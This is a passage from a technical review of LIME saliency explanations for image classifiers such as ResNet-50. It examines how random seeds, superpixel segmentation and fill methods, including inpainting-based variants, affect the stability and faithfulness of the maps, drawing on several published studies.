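The search also seems to discard the most important images. With the three-region cat photograph and a threshold of 0.5, the program would first hide the head. The tabby probability would fall to 0.20, so the program would reject that image and never hide the head again. It would keep the images without the body (0.60), without the background (0.84), and without either (0.56). The head would then be visible in every image used to fit the surrogate. With LIME's usual ridge regression, its coefficient would be zero,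 even though the prediction depends most on the head. MindfulLIME would return this result on every run. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar report that their explanations were closer than LIME's to the areas that experts had marked on the X-rays, so the problem may be less severe with their classifier and thresholds. For a cat photograph, however, the choice of threshold could determine the whole explanation.

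Fixing LIME's random seed gives the same guarantee without changing the method. Anyone with the same photograph, weights, settings and software versions can then reproduce the map, which is useful. But the user still sees only one of the many maps that LIME could have produced. If runs A and B from the start of this section each had a fixed seed, run A would always count the background as evidence for "tabby" and run B would always count it as evidence against.

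Someone can also try several seeds, then publish the one that gives a convenient result along with its reproducible map. In the earlier noise calculation, a region with a small positive limit coefficient came out negative in about one run in seven. Trying ten seeds would give about a 79% chance of finding at least one in which that region counted against the label.

Running LIME ten times on the same superpixels, with a different seed each time, shows which regions' coefficients keep their sign and how often each region reaches the top five. Averaging the ten sets of coefficients gives nearly the same result as one run with 10,000 images, so the extra computing time also improves the explanation.

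## Experiments that change the segmentation

Drawing more masks reduces the noise from LIME's random seed, but it may never make maps from different segmentations agree, because the explanation for each segmentation converges to its own limit. Most users accept whatever regions the software produces, so it matters how much the explanation depends on them.

### A different question for each segmentation

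Suppose one segmentation puts a cat's head in a single region, while another divides it into five (two ears, two eyes and the muzzle). With the single region, half of the perturbed images show the whole head and half show none of it. With five regions, only one image in 32 shows the whole head, one in 32 shows none of it, and the rest show part of it. The single region's coefficient measures how much the whole head adds to the cat score, while the left ear's coefficient measures how much that ear adds when, usually, about two of the other four pieces are missing. Both coefficients can be correct, but they measure different effects, so neither is an estimate of the other.

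A finer segmentation also makes the map noisier, because LIME has to estimate more coefficients from the same 1,000 masks, and hiding each region tends to change the image less. By default, LIME fills a hidden region with its mean colour. This erases the eyes, nose and whiskers when the region is a whole face, but barely alters a small patch of cheek. A single-pixel region would not change at all, because its mean colour is the pixel's own colour.

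A user who picks the regions deliberately, for instance to compare the ears with the eyes, has no reason to worry that other regions would give a different map. But someone who runs the package with its default settings hasn't chosen which regions to compare, and would probably be surprised that the explanation depends on quickshift's kernel size.

### Comparing maps pixel by pixel

When two maps have different regions, their coefficients don't correspond, so the maps have to be compared pixel by pixel. Each pixel is usually given the coefficient of its region, as Bansal and colleagues did. This has a drawback when regions differ in size. Suppose a linear classifier gets 0.40 of its score from the 4,000 pixels of a cat's face, with each pixel contributing equally, and nothing from 1,000 pixels of curtain beside it.

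| Segmentation | Region | Pixels | Coefficient | Coefficient per 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Face | 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A | Curtain | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Left half of the face | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | Right half of the face, with the curtain | 3,000 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

If each pixel is given its region's coefficient, the pixels in the left half of the face fall from 0.40 in A to 0.20 in B, although the classifier uses them in the same way. Dividing each coefficient by the area of its region removes this artefact. The curtain still gets some credit in B, because LIME can't separate the effects of different parts of a region. For a real network this correction is only approximate, because the coefficients of a region's pieces may not add up to the coefficient of the whole region.

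A simpler comparison looks only at which pixels LIME highlights. Here A highlights 4,000 pixels and B highlights the same 4,000 plus 1,000 more, so their Jaccard index is 0.8. Even maps that agree as closely as their regions allow will usually score below 1. Running LIME with several seeds on each segmentation and measuring the overlap between seeds in the same way provides a baseline. If maps from two segmentations overlap about as much as maps from two seeds, there is little evidence that the regions made a difference.

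### Agreement with areas marked by hand

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) made an early comparison of segmentation algorithms in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect malaria in microscope pictures of blood cells, and it reached 96.4% accuracy on the test set. They then chose 100 pictures of infected cells that each had only one visible sign of infection, and marked that sign by hand. For each of the 85 pictures that the network classified correctly, they compared the marked area with the most important region in LIME's explanation.

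Besides quickshift and SLIC, the experiments included Felzenszwalb's method and compact watershed. Felzenszwalb's method groups neighbouring pixels so that differences are small within a region and large between regions, but it gives no direct control over region size. Compact watershed treats the edges in a picture as ridges in a landscape and floods the landscape from chosen starting points, with a penalty for spreading far from them.

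| Segmentation | Average Jaccard index | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Quickshift with its default settings scored worst by a wide margin, but tuning closed about 80% of the gap to compact watershed, so the settings may matter more than the algorithm. Schallner and colleagues tuned every method except default quickshift to maximise this same index, apparently on the same pictures, so the tuned scores are probably higher than they would be on new pictures.

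The highest scores are also suspicious. An index of 0.98 that hardly varies would mean that LIME's top region matched a hand-marked outline almost exactly in nearly every picture. The calculation may have counted pixels as agreeing when neither LIME nor the person had marked them. If each marked a different 1% of the picture, 98% of the pixels would then agree, although the true Jaccard index would be zero. Schallner and colleagues don't describe such a calculation, but if they used one, the ranking would largely reflect how small the top region was. They mention that compact watershed produced very small, evenly sized regions.

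Even if the numbers are right, they measure plausibility, which is how well the explanation matches the hand-marked area where a person would look for malaria. The network may have used other parts of the image. Small, compact regions also suit a single dark spot in a plain cell. Schallner and colleagues expect that compact watershed could do worse on large or uneven features, which would include most cats.

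### The size and number of regions

Bansal and colleagues illustrate the effect of region size with a method simpler than LIME. They slide a square patch across the picture and record how much the score falls at each position. Their pictures showed a tennis ball on a black background, so the location of the evidence was known. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch and became larger than the ball. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels produced a blank map, because hiding so little of the ball barely changed the score.

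LIME has the same problem with large regions, because it spreads the credit for each one over everything inside it. With small regions, it is less likely to produce a blank map, because it hides about half of the other regions at the same time, and a small piece of the ball can then affect the prediction. But each piece still has only a small effect, which is easily lost in the noise.

A photograph of a golden retriever shows the same trade-off. In *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Visual Explainability Methods for Image Classification*, Keak (2026) used LIME to explain a ResNet-18's label for the photograph with 30, 100 and 200 regions. With 30, some regions combined parts of the dog with the road behind it, and LIME highlighted both. With 100, the ears, eyes and mouth were in separate regions. With 200, the top five regions were hard to relate to a dog. Keak preferred the map with 100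 regions, but that is a judgement about readability, and the map with 30 might describe the network's behaviour just as accurately at a coarser scale.

In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues on 1,735 ImageNet photographs, changing the number of superpixels moved LIME's average insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the random seed did. This ratio is very misleading for a single photograph, because they averaged the scores over all the photographs for each setting and then compared the standard deviations of those averages. Averaging largely cancels out seed effects, but if changing the number of superpixels tends to shift every photograph's score in the same direction, that shift remains.

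We can estimate the size of the distortion. For ResNet-50, the standard deviation across seeds for a single photograph averaged 0.042. If the effects on different photographs are independent, the standard deviation of the average over 1,735 photographs is

$$\frac{0.042}{\sqrt{1735}} \approx 0.001$$

Multiplying this by 130.5 gives a standard deviation of about 0.13 when the number of superpixels changes. If that change affected every photograph equally, its effect would be about three times the seed's effect on one photograph (0.13 divided by 0.042). The true ratio for one photograph could be higher, because new regions will also have effects that differ between photographs and partly cancel in the average. Three is a rough estimate for a single cat picture, but a much better one than 130.5.

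The insertion score itself may also account for some of the shift. When the image is split into a few large regions, each step of the test adds a big piece of the picture, including any background that shares a region with the cat. Using many small regions allows the most useful pieces to be added first, if LIME has ranked them correctly. The score can therefore change with the segmentation even when the explanations are equally faithful at their own scale.

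### Nine segmentations of scanned documents

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues made a more detailed comparison in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*. They retrained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, which contains 400,000 greyscale document scans in 16 classes. They then explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confused.

The alternatives to quickshift and SLIC used the layout of the page. Text-recognition software drew a box around each piece of text, and each box became a region. Other segmentations divided pages into plain rectangular grids, which ignore the content, or combined the boxes with increasingly fine grids. LIME filled hidden regions with black. It used Euclidean distance, but with a milder kernel than the one that makes nearly all weights vanish, and without a ridge penalty, so vanishing weights probably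 don't explain the results.

Rank agreement is the average Spearman correlation between runs, and higher is better in every column except deletion.

| Segmentation | Rank agreement | Surrogate's R² | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 by 4 grid only | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
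| Text boxes, rest of the page as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes and 4 by 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and 10 by 10 grid | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Text boxes and 20 by 10 grid | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes and 30 by 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Quickshift, LIME's default, was the least stable, and its insertion score was close to zero. Its deletion score looks good because the network's confidence fell quickly as the top regions were removed, but confidence may fall quickly whichever parts of a page turn black. The study doesn't include a comparison with regions removed in random order, which would show whether quickshift's ranking contributed to the drop.

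The text boxes did best on insertion and deletion, but their scores aren't fully comparable with the others. When the text boxes are the only regions, LIME apparently never hides the rest of the page, so the insertion test starts with the margins and ruled lines already visible. When the rest of the page became its own region, the insertion score fell from 0.76 to 0.18 with the same boxes. The 4 by 4 grid's deletion score is uncertain because Telnoff and colleagues report it as 0.126 in their table and 0.389 in their text, where they use the higher number to argue that coarse grids mix evidence with background.

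### Region count and region shape

Telnoff and colleagues' results suggest that stability depends more on the number of regions than on how well the regions match the structure of the document, although they attribute the stability of their best segmentations partly to that match. The most stable segmentation was the 4 by 4 grid, which cuts through words and tables but has only 16 regions. Among the segmentations that combine text boxes with a grid, agreement fell steadily from 0.84 to 0.62 as the grid became finer, although the boxes stayed the same. They also found, picture by picture, that explanations with more regions were less consistent.

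The earlier formula for noise relative to signal, $\frac{d}{n} \cdot \frac{1-R^2}{R^2}$, predicts a decline of this size. If the ratio is $r$, the correlation between two runs is roughly $1/(1+r)$. With 1,000 masks and an R² of 0.25, the correlation would be 0.95 for 16 regions, 0.77 for 100 and 0.53 for 300. The number of regions, without any effect of their shape, could therefore explain most of the difference in stability. Quickshift may have done so badly mainly because it splits dense text into a very large number of regions.

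Using many superpixels can also inflate the surrogate's R². Quickshift had a higher R² than SLIC but much lower agreement between runs, perhaps because its many coefficients fit the scores partly by chance. With 300 coefficients and 1,000 masks, R² would be about 0.3 even if the scores were pure noise. The slight rise in R² for the finest grids could have the same cause.

To isolate the effect of shape, an experiment has to compare segmentations with the same number of regions. Ideally the region sizes should match too, since one segmentation with 50 regions might have a single region that covers half the picture. A plain grid is a useful control. If SLIC with 49 regions is no more stable or faithful than a 7 by 7 grid, then following the edges in the picture only makes the map easier to read.

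### The identification codes

Shape clearly mattered for one purpose, finding small pieces of evidence. Many RVL-CDIP documents carry identification codes that differ between classes, and a network can use them as a shortcut instead of learning what an invoice looks like. Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which the codes affected 25% to 50% of predictions and covering them reduced the networks' accuracy.

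In a manual check of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes as segments ranked the code as the most important region in 15. When SLIC segmented those same 15 documents, LIME ranked a region containing the code among the top five in only five of them. In the other ten, the region's average rank was about 39, and the lowest was 71. Someone who looked only at the highlighted SLIC regions would have missed the shortcut in those ten documents.

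This comparison is one-sided because it includes only cases where the text boxes found the code. There may be other documents where SLIC ranked the code first and the text boxes did not. But the independent evidence that networks rely on the codes makes the result fairly convincing.

If one superpixel contains an entire code and some blank paper, hiding it removes the code, so its coefficient should be just as large as that of a box around the code alone. Telnoff and colleagues think that SLIC diluted the codes' importance by merging them with the surrounding background, but this can't be the whole explanation. Splitting a code is more harmful. If the network needs the whole code and four superpixels each contain a piece, each gets only an eighth of the full coefficient by the $1/2^{p-1}$ rule. Noise makes coefficients this small hard to rank.

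In cat photographs, the closest parallel is a small cue such as a collar tag or a photographer's watermark. A box around the watermark would reveal a network's reliance on it, while SLIC or quickshift could split it among several regions. The 4 by 4 grid would be very stable, but each cell covers a sixteenth of the picture, so the grid could not separate the watermark's effect from that of the fur beside it.

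The ranking of the algorithms is less likely to hold for a photograph of a cat on a sofa. The photograph has larger areas of similar colour than a page of text, so quickshift should produce fewer regions. Fur has no equivalent of text boxes, and black patches may affect a photograph differently from a white page. The effect of the region count should still hold, because more regions mean more coefficients to estimate from the same number of masks.

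### Regions drawn by hand

If no algorithm finds the right regions, a person can draw them. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) presents a tool that lets the user outline an object or upload a finished outline. The program then divides the inside and the outside separately, so no region crosses the outline. The user can choose how finely to divide each part. Outlining the cat would prevent an ear from sharing a region with the curtain, and would allow small regions on the face and large ones on the wall. Hryniewska and colleagues mention zebra stripes as a pattern that disrupts automatic segmentation, and a tabby's stripes could do the same.

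One experiment tested a tool that uses hand-drawn outlines by adding random noise to pictures of ten handwritten digits and measuring how much the explanations changed. The tool's maps were about as stable as LIME's with little noise and more stable with strong noise. The extra stability is partly built into the method, since the hand-drawn outline stays in place while LIME has to segment each noisy picture again. The experiment also used only ten digits and a very small network, so it is weak evidence about ResNet-50 and photographs.

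In one study, 20 people examined an Inception v3 network on five pictures and particularly valued being able to select their own regions. Hryniewska and colleagues also point out the main weakness of this approach: people won't outline something they don't expect to matter. Someone checking a cat prediction will outline the cat, and perhaps its eyes and ears, but leave the watermark in a large background region. LIME could still give that region a high coefficient, but the map wouldn't show which part of the background was responsible. Automatic segmentation, which doesn't depend on a person's expectations, may therefore be better for finding unexpected shortcuts.

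The tool also lets the user recolour, rotate, enlarge or remove the outlined object and see how the prediction changes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, changing the lesion's colour changed the top label from a harmless mole (55% probability) to a different kind of growth (nearly 100%). An ordinary LIME map could show that the lesion mattered, but not that colour was the reason. Recolouring a ginger cat would similarly reveal any reliance on orange fur, which LIME can hide when it fills superpixels with their mean colour.

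### Regions from a large pretrained model

A large model trained to outline objects can draw the segments automatically. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduces DSEG-LIME, which uses one such model, Segment Anything. The model produces overlapping outlines, such as those of a car, its door and its windscreen. DSEG-LIME discards any outline smaller than 500 pixels, arranges the rest in a tree with whole objects above their parts, and at first uses only the whole objects. It assigns leftover pixels to the nearest region and then runs LIME as usual. The user can also ask for a second round, which splits the most important objects into their parts and explains the prediction again.

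The 500-pixel limit could hide small cues. At ResNet-50's input size, 500 pixels is about 1% of the picture, or a square 22 pixels wide. A collar tag or an eye could easily be smaller.

Knab and colleagues compared DSEG-LIME with quickshift, SLIC, Felzenszwalb's method and watershed on 100 pictures. They adjusted the other algorithms to produce similar numbers of regions, about 21 on average, so this experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of region shape than the one on documents. The table shows the results for ordinary LIME with each segmentation on ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50 and one of the networks they tested. The last two columns count the pictures whose prediction changed when they removed the highlighted regions, and those whose prediction stayed the same when they kept only those regions.

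| Segmentation | Share of the picture highlighted | Changed without the regions | Unchanged with only the regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 22% | 56 | 48 |
| SLIC | 17% | 40 | 42 |
| Felzenszwalb | 15% | 39 | 37 |
| Quickshift | 14% | 31 | 26 |
| Watershed | 13% | 31 | 29 |

Segment Anything did best on both tests, but it also highlighted the largest area. The number of changed predictions in the table follows the highlighted area almost exactly. Removing more of a picture is more likely to change its label, and keeping more is more likely to preserve it, even if the regions are no better chosen. The comparison matched the number of regions but not their size, so these results can't show how much of Segment Anything's advantage comes from the shape of its regions.

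Another test removed regions one at a time, in order of importance, and measured the area under the confidence curve until the label changed. Lower values are better. On ResNet-101 with ordinary LIME, Segment Anything and SLIC both scored 0.59, while watershed scored 0.52. On EfficientNetB4, the main network in the study, Segment Anything scored 1.12, clearly worse than SLIC's 0.81. It did much better on that network with LIME variants such as GLIME, with which it scored 0.45. It isn't clear why the variant mattered so much here, since it made little difference on most other tests.

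The new regions did not make LIME more repeatable on ResNet-101 either. Over 16 runs, the standard deviation of a coefficient averaged 0.021 with the new regions, compared with 0.018 or 0.019 with the other segmentations. The earlier estimate of the seed noise, $2s/\sqrt{n}$, depends on the shape of the regions only through the residuals $s$. With the 256 masks that Knab and colleagues used, noise of 0.02 corresponds to residuals of 0.16, close to the 0.15 assumed in the earlier example.

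Object outlines can also fail completely. In a photograph of a hermit crab on sand, Segment Anything treated the entire picture as one region, which left LIME with nothing to compare. SLIC still divided the picture, so LIME could produce an explanation. A white cat on a white blanket might cause the same failure in Segment Anything.

### Segmentation compared with the choice of method

Knab and colleagues also ran each segmentation with four versions of the explanation method (LIME, S-LIME, GLIME and BayLIME). On EfficientNetB4, removing the highlighted regions changed the prediction for 72 to 74 pictures with Segment Anything, 39 or 40 with SLIC, and 33 to 35 with quickshift, depending on the version. Switching versions therefore changed the count by at most two pictures, while switching segmentations changed it by up to about 40.

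In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024, presented at a conference in 2025), Pihlgren and Främling conclude more broadly that segmentation and smoothing affect the quality of image explanations more than the choice of perturbation-based method does. The results of Knab and colleagues agree with this, but there are two reasons for caution about those results. With only about 21 regions, 256 masks leave little noise for the stabilised versions to remove, so the methods had little opportunity to differ. The segmentation also changed how much of the picture each explanation covered, which directly affects the scores.

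### Whether object-shaped regions make any map look right

In a study by Knab and colleagues, 87 participants rated explanations of 20 pictures from 1 to 5. DSEG-LIME, which uses Segment Anything to divide up the picture, averaged 4.16, compared with 3.25 for explanations using Felzenszwalb's method and 1.99 for those using quickshift. One objection is that the neat outlines come from Segment Anything and would look convincing whatever the classifier had used.

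The objection is correct about the outline. One hypothetical network recognises cats by their faces, and another has learned to rely on a collar. The coefficients below are invented.

| Region | Network that uses the face | Network that uses the collar |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cat as one region | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Face as a separate region | 0.70 | 0 |
| Body as a separate region | 0 | 0 |
| Collar as a separate region | 0 | 0.70 |

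When the whole cat is one region, LIME highlights the same silhouette for both networks. Most people would take this as a sign that the network recognises cats properly, but only one of the two does. The map is accurate, because hiding the cat lowers both scores, though it doesn't show whether a network is relying on good or bad evidence inside the outline.

The objection goes too far if it means that the map will highlight the cat regardless of the classifier. If a network relied on the sofa, the sofa's region would get the high coefficient and the cat's would be near zero. Large regions can even make it less likely that the map highlights the cat by accident. If LIME highlighted three of 21 regions at random, it would include the cat's single region one time in seven. With 50 superpixels, 15 of them on the cat, five random highlights would include at least one piece of the cat about 85%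 of the time. However, random highlights are harder to recognize as noise when they fill object-shaped regions than when they are scattered fragments.

Knab and colleagues randomised the network's weights and counted how often the explanation then led to a different prediction. For ordinary LIME on ResNet-101, this happened for 85 pictures with Segment Anything and for 81 to 92 with the other segmentations. This doesn't settle the matter, because a network with random weights will usually predict something else anyway. A more direct test would keep the photograph and its regions fixed, swap in a network known to rely on the collar, and check whether people could tell the two maps apart.

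Splitting the object into parts is the natural remedy, and it can make the explanation much more useful. When EfficientNetB4 labelled a cross between a horse and a zebra "zebra", the first round of DSEG-LIME highlighted the whole animal, and the second highlighted the parts with zebra-like stripes. But the second round lost most of the method's measured advantage. On EfficientNetB4 with ordinary LIME, the number of predictions that changed without the highlighted regions fell from 72 to 45, compared with 39 for SLIC. The number that stayed the same with only those regions fell from 77 to 63, below SLIC's 74.

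## Experiments that change what replaces a hidden region

LIME also has to fill each hidden region with something, because ResNet-50 requires a colour for every pixel. A coefficient therefore measures the effect of replacing a region with its fill, which isn't the same as the effect of removing the region.

### A black cat's flank

Suppose the flank of a plain black cat forms one superpixel, and its pixels have values between 8 and 14 on a scale from 0 to 255, with a mean of 11. LIME's default fill sets them all to 11, so no pixel changes by more than 3. The network receives almost the same picture whether LIME hides the flank or shows it, so the flank's coefficient will be close to zero even if the network relies heavily on dark fur, much as it was for a linear model whose pixels matched the fill.

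The table compares several fills for the flank while the rest of the photograph stays visible. The probabilities are invented.

| What replaces the flank | Probability of "Egyptian cat" | Apparent effect of the flank |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original photograph) | 0.60 | |
| Its mean colour | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Black | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Grey | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| White | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| A generated sofa cushion | 0.30 | 0.30 |
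| Generated black fur | 0.60 | 0 |

Each number is correct for the replacement it measures. Black has almost no effect on this cat image, though it may look like a neutral choice. White has the largest effect, but some of that may come from the bright, sharp-edged patch it adds.

Trying more colours doesn't always help. Lindl and colleagues tested LIME on a photograph from ImageNet's "Band Aid" class with eight plain fills, including the region's mean colour, the mean colour of its neighbours, black and the median colour along the picture's border. LIME didn't rank the plaster first with any of them. One reason they give is that a fill can resemble the region it replaces. Another is that the outline can reveal the content, since a flat patch in the shape of a plaster still looks like a plaster. They argue that the plaster should have ranked first because the network's output was sensitive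 to those pixels, which is suggestive but doesn't settle what the prediction depended on.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, tested how often Inception v3 still classified a photograph of a bird correctly after the bird was replaced. They used 1,000 photographs and followed the bird's outline exactly in each. The model classified 92.3% of the originals correctly, compared with 26.4% when the bird was blurred, 13.3% when it was filled with grey and 4.4% when it was filled with random noise. With generated background in place of the bird, the model was still correct 8.9% of the time, perhaps because the surroundings give clues to the species.

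Blurring a hidden region leaves more of the original image information in place than the other replacements do. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 whole photographs with a radius of 10 pixels, the original label still had an average probability of 0.32. That blur is ten times as wide as the strongest one shown for SLICE.

### Half-hidden photographs and jigsaw puzzles

Simple fills also produce images unlike those in the training data. ImageNet has very few photographs with half their area covered in flat patches, so there is little reason to expect a network trained on it to score such images sensibly. In one example from Agarwal and Nguyen, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph as a freight car with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square reduced this to 0.391. Greying out much of the background instead, with the car still in view, reduced it to 0.003.

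To see where the lost probability goes, Agarwal and Nguyen took 200 photographs, made 500 perturbed versions of each with a grey fill, and recorded ResNet-50's top label for all 100,000 images. About 20.5% of the labels were jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-woods (a frilly grey-brown mushroom). An even spread over the 1,000 classes would have given these three 0.3%. The photographs were not chosen at random. Agarwal and Nguyen picked 100 on which their own method was more stable than LIME and 100 on which it was less stable. The exact share could therefore differ for other photographs, but the concentration in these three classes is far too large to be due to chance.

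Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found the same drift with a black fill. They divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out an increasing number of them. With half of the patches blacked out, ResNet-50's labels were concentrated on maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With only a quarter blacked out, the new labels already had little to do with the picture, and many labels changed even when the least conspicuous patches were removed first.

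This can distort a LIME map as well as make it noisier. If greying out a large piece of carpet makes a cat photograph look more like a puzzle, the tabby probability falls, and the carpet gets a positive coefficient for "tabby" without containing any evidence of a cat. The opposite can happen when the fill makes a label more likely. "Carton" was the top label for the Carleton students' Birman, and if hiding almost any region raises the probability of "carton", all its coefficients shift downwards.

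Jain and colleagues also ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fills: black, white and six fully saturated colours. They compared the top-ranked patches for each pair of fills and found barely more overlap than between randomly chosen patches. This is the most direct evidence that the fill can determine the explanation, although sampling noise probably contributed to the low overlap. With 196 patches, 1,000 masks and an R² of 0.25, the earlier formula gives a correlation of only 0.63 between two runs with the same fill. The fills were also harsher than LIME's default, which replaces each superpixel with its mean colour and so roughly keeps the photograph's colours and large shapes.

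A user can check for this drift without running the network again, because LIME already computes every class's probability for each perturbed image. If the most common top labels for perturbed copies of a cat photograph are other cats and household objects, the scores are probably informative. If they are "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze", the map mostly reflects how the network responds to patches.

### Filling the holes with generated content

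Agarwal and Nguyen proposed LIME-G, which fills the masked regions of each photograph using an inpainter, a neural network that generates content to match the surroundings. Their inpainter, DeepFill-v1, was also trained on ImageNet. The rest of LIME stays the same. With these fills, the top labels of the perturbed images were spread almost evenly over the classes.

The comparison of the two methods used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50, five random seeds and 500 perturbed images per run. The table gives the average similarity between maps made with two different seeds.

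| Measure | Superpixels | LIME, grey fill | LIME-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Spearman correlation | 150 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| SSIM | 50 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| SSIM | 150 | 0.16 | 0.37 |

LIME-G was more stable in every row, but with 150 superpixels neither method was very repeatable. The description mentions Euclidean distance, as in the related experiment by Bansal and colleagues, so a badly matched kernel may have made both methods look worse than they would with the package's defaults.

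Another test varied the number of superpixels instead of the seed. In *Explaining an image classifier's decisions using generative models*, the conference version of the study, Agarwal and Nguyen compared each photograph's map for 50 superpixels with its map for 150. LIME-G's maps agreed more closely than LIME's on all three measures they used, with an advantage of about 200% on SSIM and Spearman correlation.

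Much of that advantage may be seed noise in another form. Two noisy maps can't agree with each other better than their own repeatability allows. Even if the underlying explanations for 50 and 150 superpixels were identical, the expected correlation would be only about the square root of the product of the two seed correlations:

$$\text{LIME: } \sqrt{0.57 \times 0.16} \approx 0.30 \qquad \text{LIME-G: } \sqrt{0.67 \times 0.38} \approx 0.50$$

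LIME-G would then score about 1.7 times as high as LIME without being any less sensitive to the segmentation. If "200%" means twice as high, noise could explain most of the difference.

The paper's photograph of a kuvasz, a large white dog, shows most clearly why the noise was lower. The images with greyed-out regions got probabilities near zero whichever regions were hidden, so the surrogate had almost no variation to fit. The inpainted images kept high probabilities unless the dog's eye was removed, and LIME-G highlighted the eye with every seed.

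LIME-G also did slightly better than LIME on two of three accuracy tests. Its error in locating the labelled object was 26.6%, against 28.1% for LIME, and its deletion score was 0.117, against 0.136 (lower is better for both). The two methods were about equal on the third test, which classifies a crop around the highlighted area.

### A newer inpainter

In a July 2026 study, Lindl and colleagues introduced LILI (Leveraging Inpainting for Local Interpretability), which replaces DeepFill with LaMa. LaMa is a later inpainter with 27 million parameters, and its layers can use the whole image at once. It is fast enough to fill 1,000 masked images per explanation, but the best current inpainters are too slow for that.

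LILI also widens the masked regions. Superpixel borders rarely follow an object exactly, so a thin rim of it often stays visible, and LaMa can rebuild the object from that rim. In one example, the mask covered three rose hips but left traces of their edges, and LaMa painted the rose hips back. When Lindl and colleagues extended the mask by a few pixels in every direction, LaMa painted background instead. In another of their examples, the object remained when the mask was not extended, but an 8-pixel extension removed it and the classifier's confidence fell sharply.

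Lindl and colleagues used Inception v3 in all their experiments. They first measured how realistic the perturbed images were with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a network's internal features for two sets of images. A lower FID means the sets are more similar. Against 10,000 real photographs, LILI's perturbed images scored 6.7, LIME's mean-colour images 30.5 and LIME-G's 56.5. By this measure, the images from LIME-G's older inpainter, DeepFill, were less like real photographs than those with LIME's plain patches. They used a reimplementation of LIME-G, and DeepFill may handle quickshift's scattered holes poorly, but the result suggests that generated content isn't automatically more realistic.

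FID doesn't measure whether the inpainter removed anything. An inpainter that restored every hidden region perfectly would score almost zero, but it would make LIME useless because all 1,000 perturbed images would be identical to the original photograph.

For faithfulness, they used the same crop test on which LIME and LIME-G had tied. It cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains the highlighted area, enlarges it to the network's input size and classifies it. If the rectangle covers a share $a$ of the picture and the class probability for the crop is $p$, the score is

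$$\log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log p$$

A small rectangle that the network still recognises gets a low score, which is good. The table gives the averages over 100 photographs.

| Pixels added around each hole | LILI | LIME-G | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.77 | −1.64 | −1.63 |
| 3 | −1.82 | −1.70 | |
| 5 | −1.73 | −1.65 | |
| 8 | −1.69 | −1.74 | |

LILI's best average beats LIME's by 0.19. That is equivalent to a rectangle about 17% smaller at the same probability, or a probability about 21% higher for a rectangle of the same size. This modest gain is not very certain, because scores vary so much between photographs that each average has a standard error of roughly 0.08, and because Lindl and colleagues chose the best extension on the same 100 photographs. The test needs no fill, so it doesn't favour any method's way of hiding regions. But the crop includes everything inside the rectangle,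 and a recognisable crop doesn't prove that the highlighted superpixels drove the original prediction.

LILI took 12 to 13 seconds per explanation, compared with about 9 for LIME-G and 4.4 for LIME. LIME could draw nearly three times as many masks in the time LILI takes.

### Why generated fills can be more or less stable

Lindl and colleagues also included both inpainting methods, with the holes extended by 5 pixels, in the ten-run test where plain LIME reached a rank agreement of 0.889. Agreement was 0.852 for LILI and 0.723 for LIME-G. These values correspond to average correlations between pairs of runs of 0.88 for LIME, 0.84 for LILI and 0.69 for LIME-G. LIME-G was more stable than LIME in the 2019 experiment but clearly less stable in this one.

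A generated fill can reduce seed noise by keeping the scores of perturbed images from collapsing to zero, which gives the surrogate more to fit. But it also adds noise by making each region's effect depend more on the others. With the mean-colour fill, a hidden cat's ear always becomes the same brown triangle. An inpainter might restore the ear if the rest of the head is visible and paint wallpaper if the head is missing too. The surrogate can't represent this difference, so its residuals grow. Lindl and colleagues suspect that this dependence and the overlap between extended holes caused the lower agreement.

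Whether a generated fill helps probably depends on which fill it replaces. The 2019 study's grey fill had pushed many scores close to zero, which left a lot of room for inpainting to improve the results. With the 2026 study's mean-colour fill, the method was already fairly stable, and the interactions added by the generated fill could only make it worse. This is a guess, because the two studies also differ in classifier, segmentation and probably kernel. Comparing all four fills on one network would test it.

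Stability also depends on the photograph. Agarwal and Nguyen found that LIME-G was more stable than LIME mainly on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, and less stable on birds and medium-sized objects. In the second group, the classifier often still gave the inpainted images a high probability whichever regions were removed, so the surrogate had as little variation to fit as when all the scores are near zero. A cat that fills a third of the frame could easily belong to that group.

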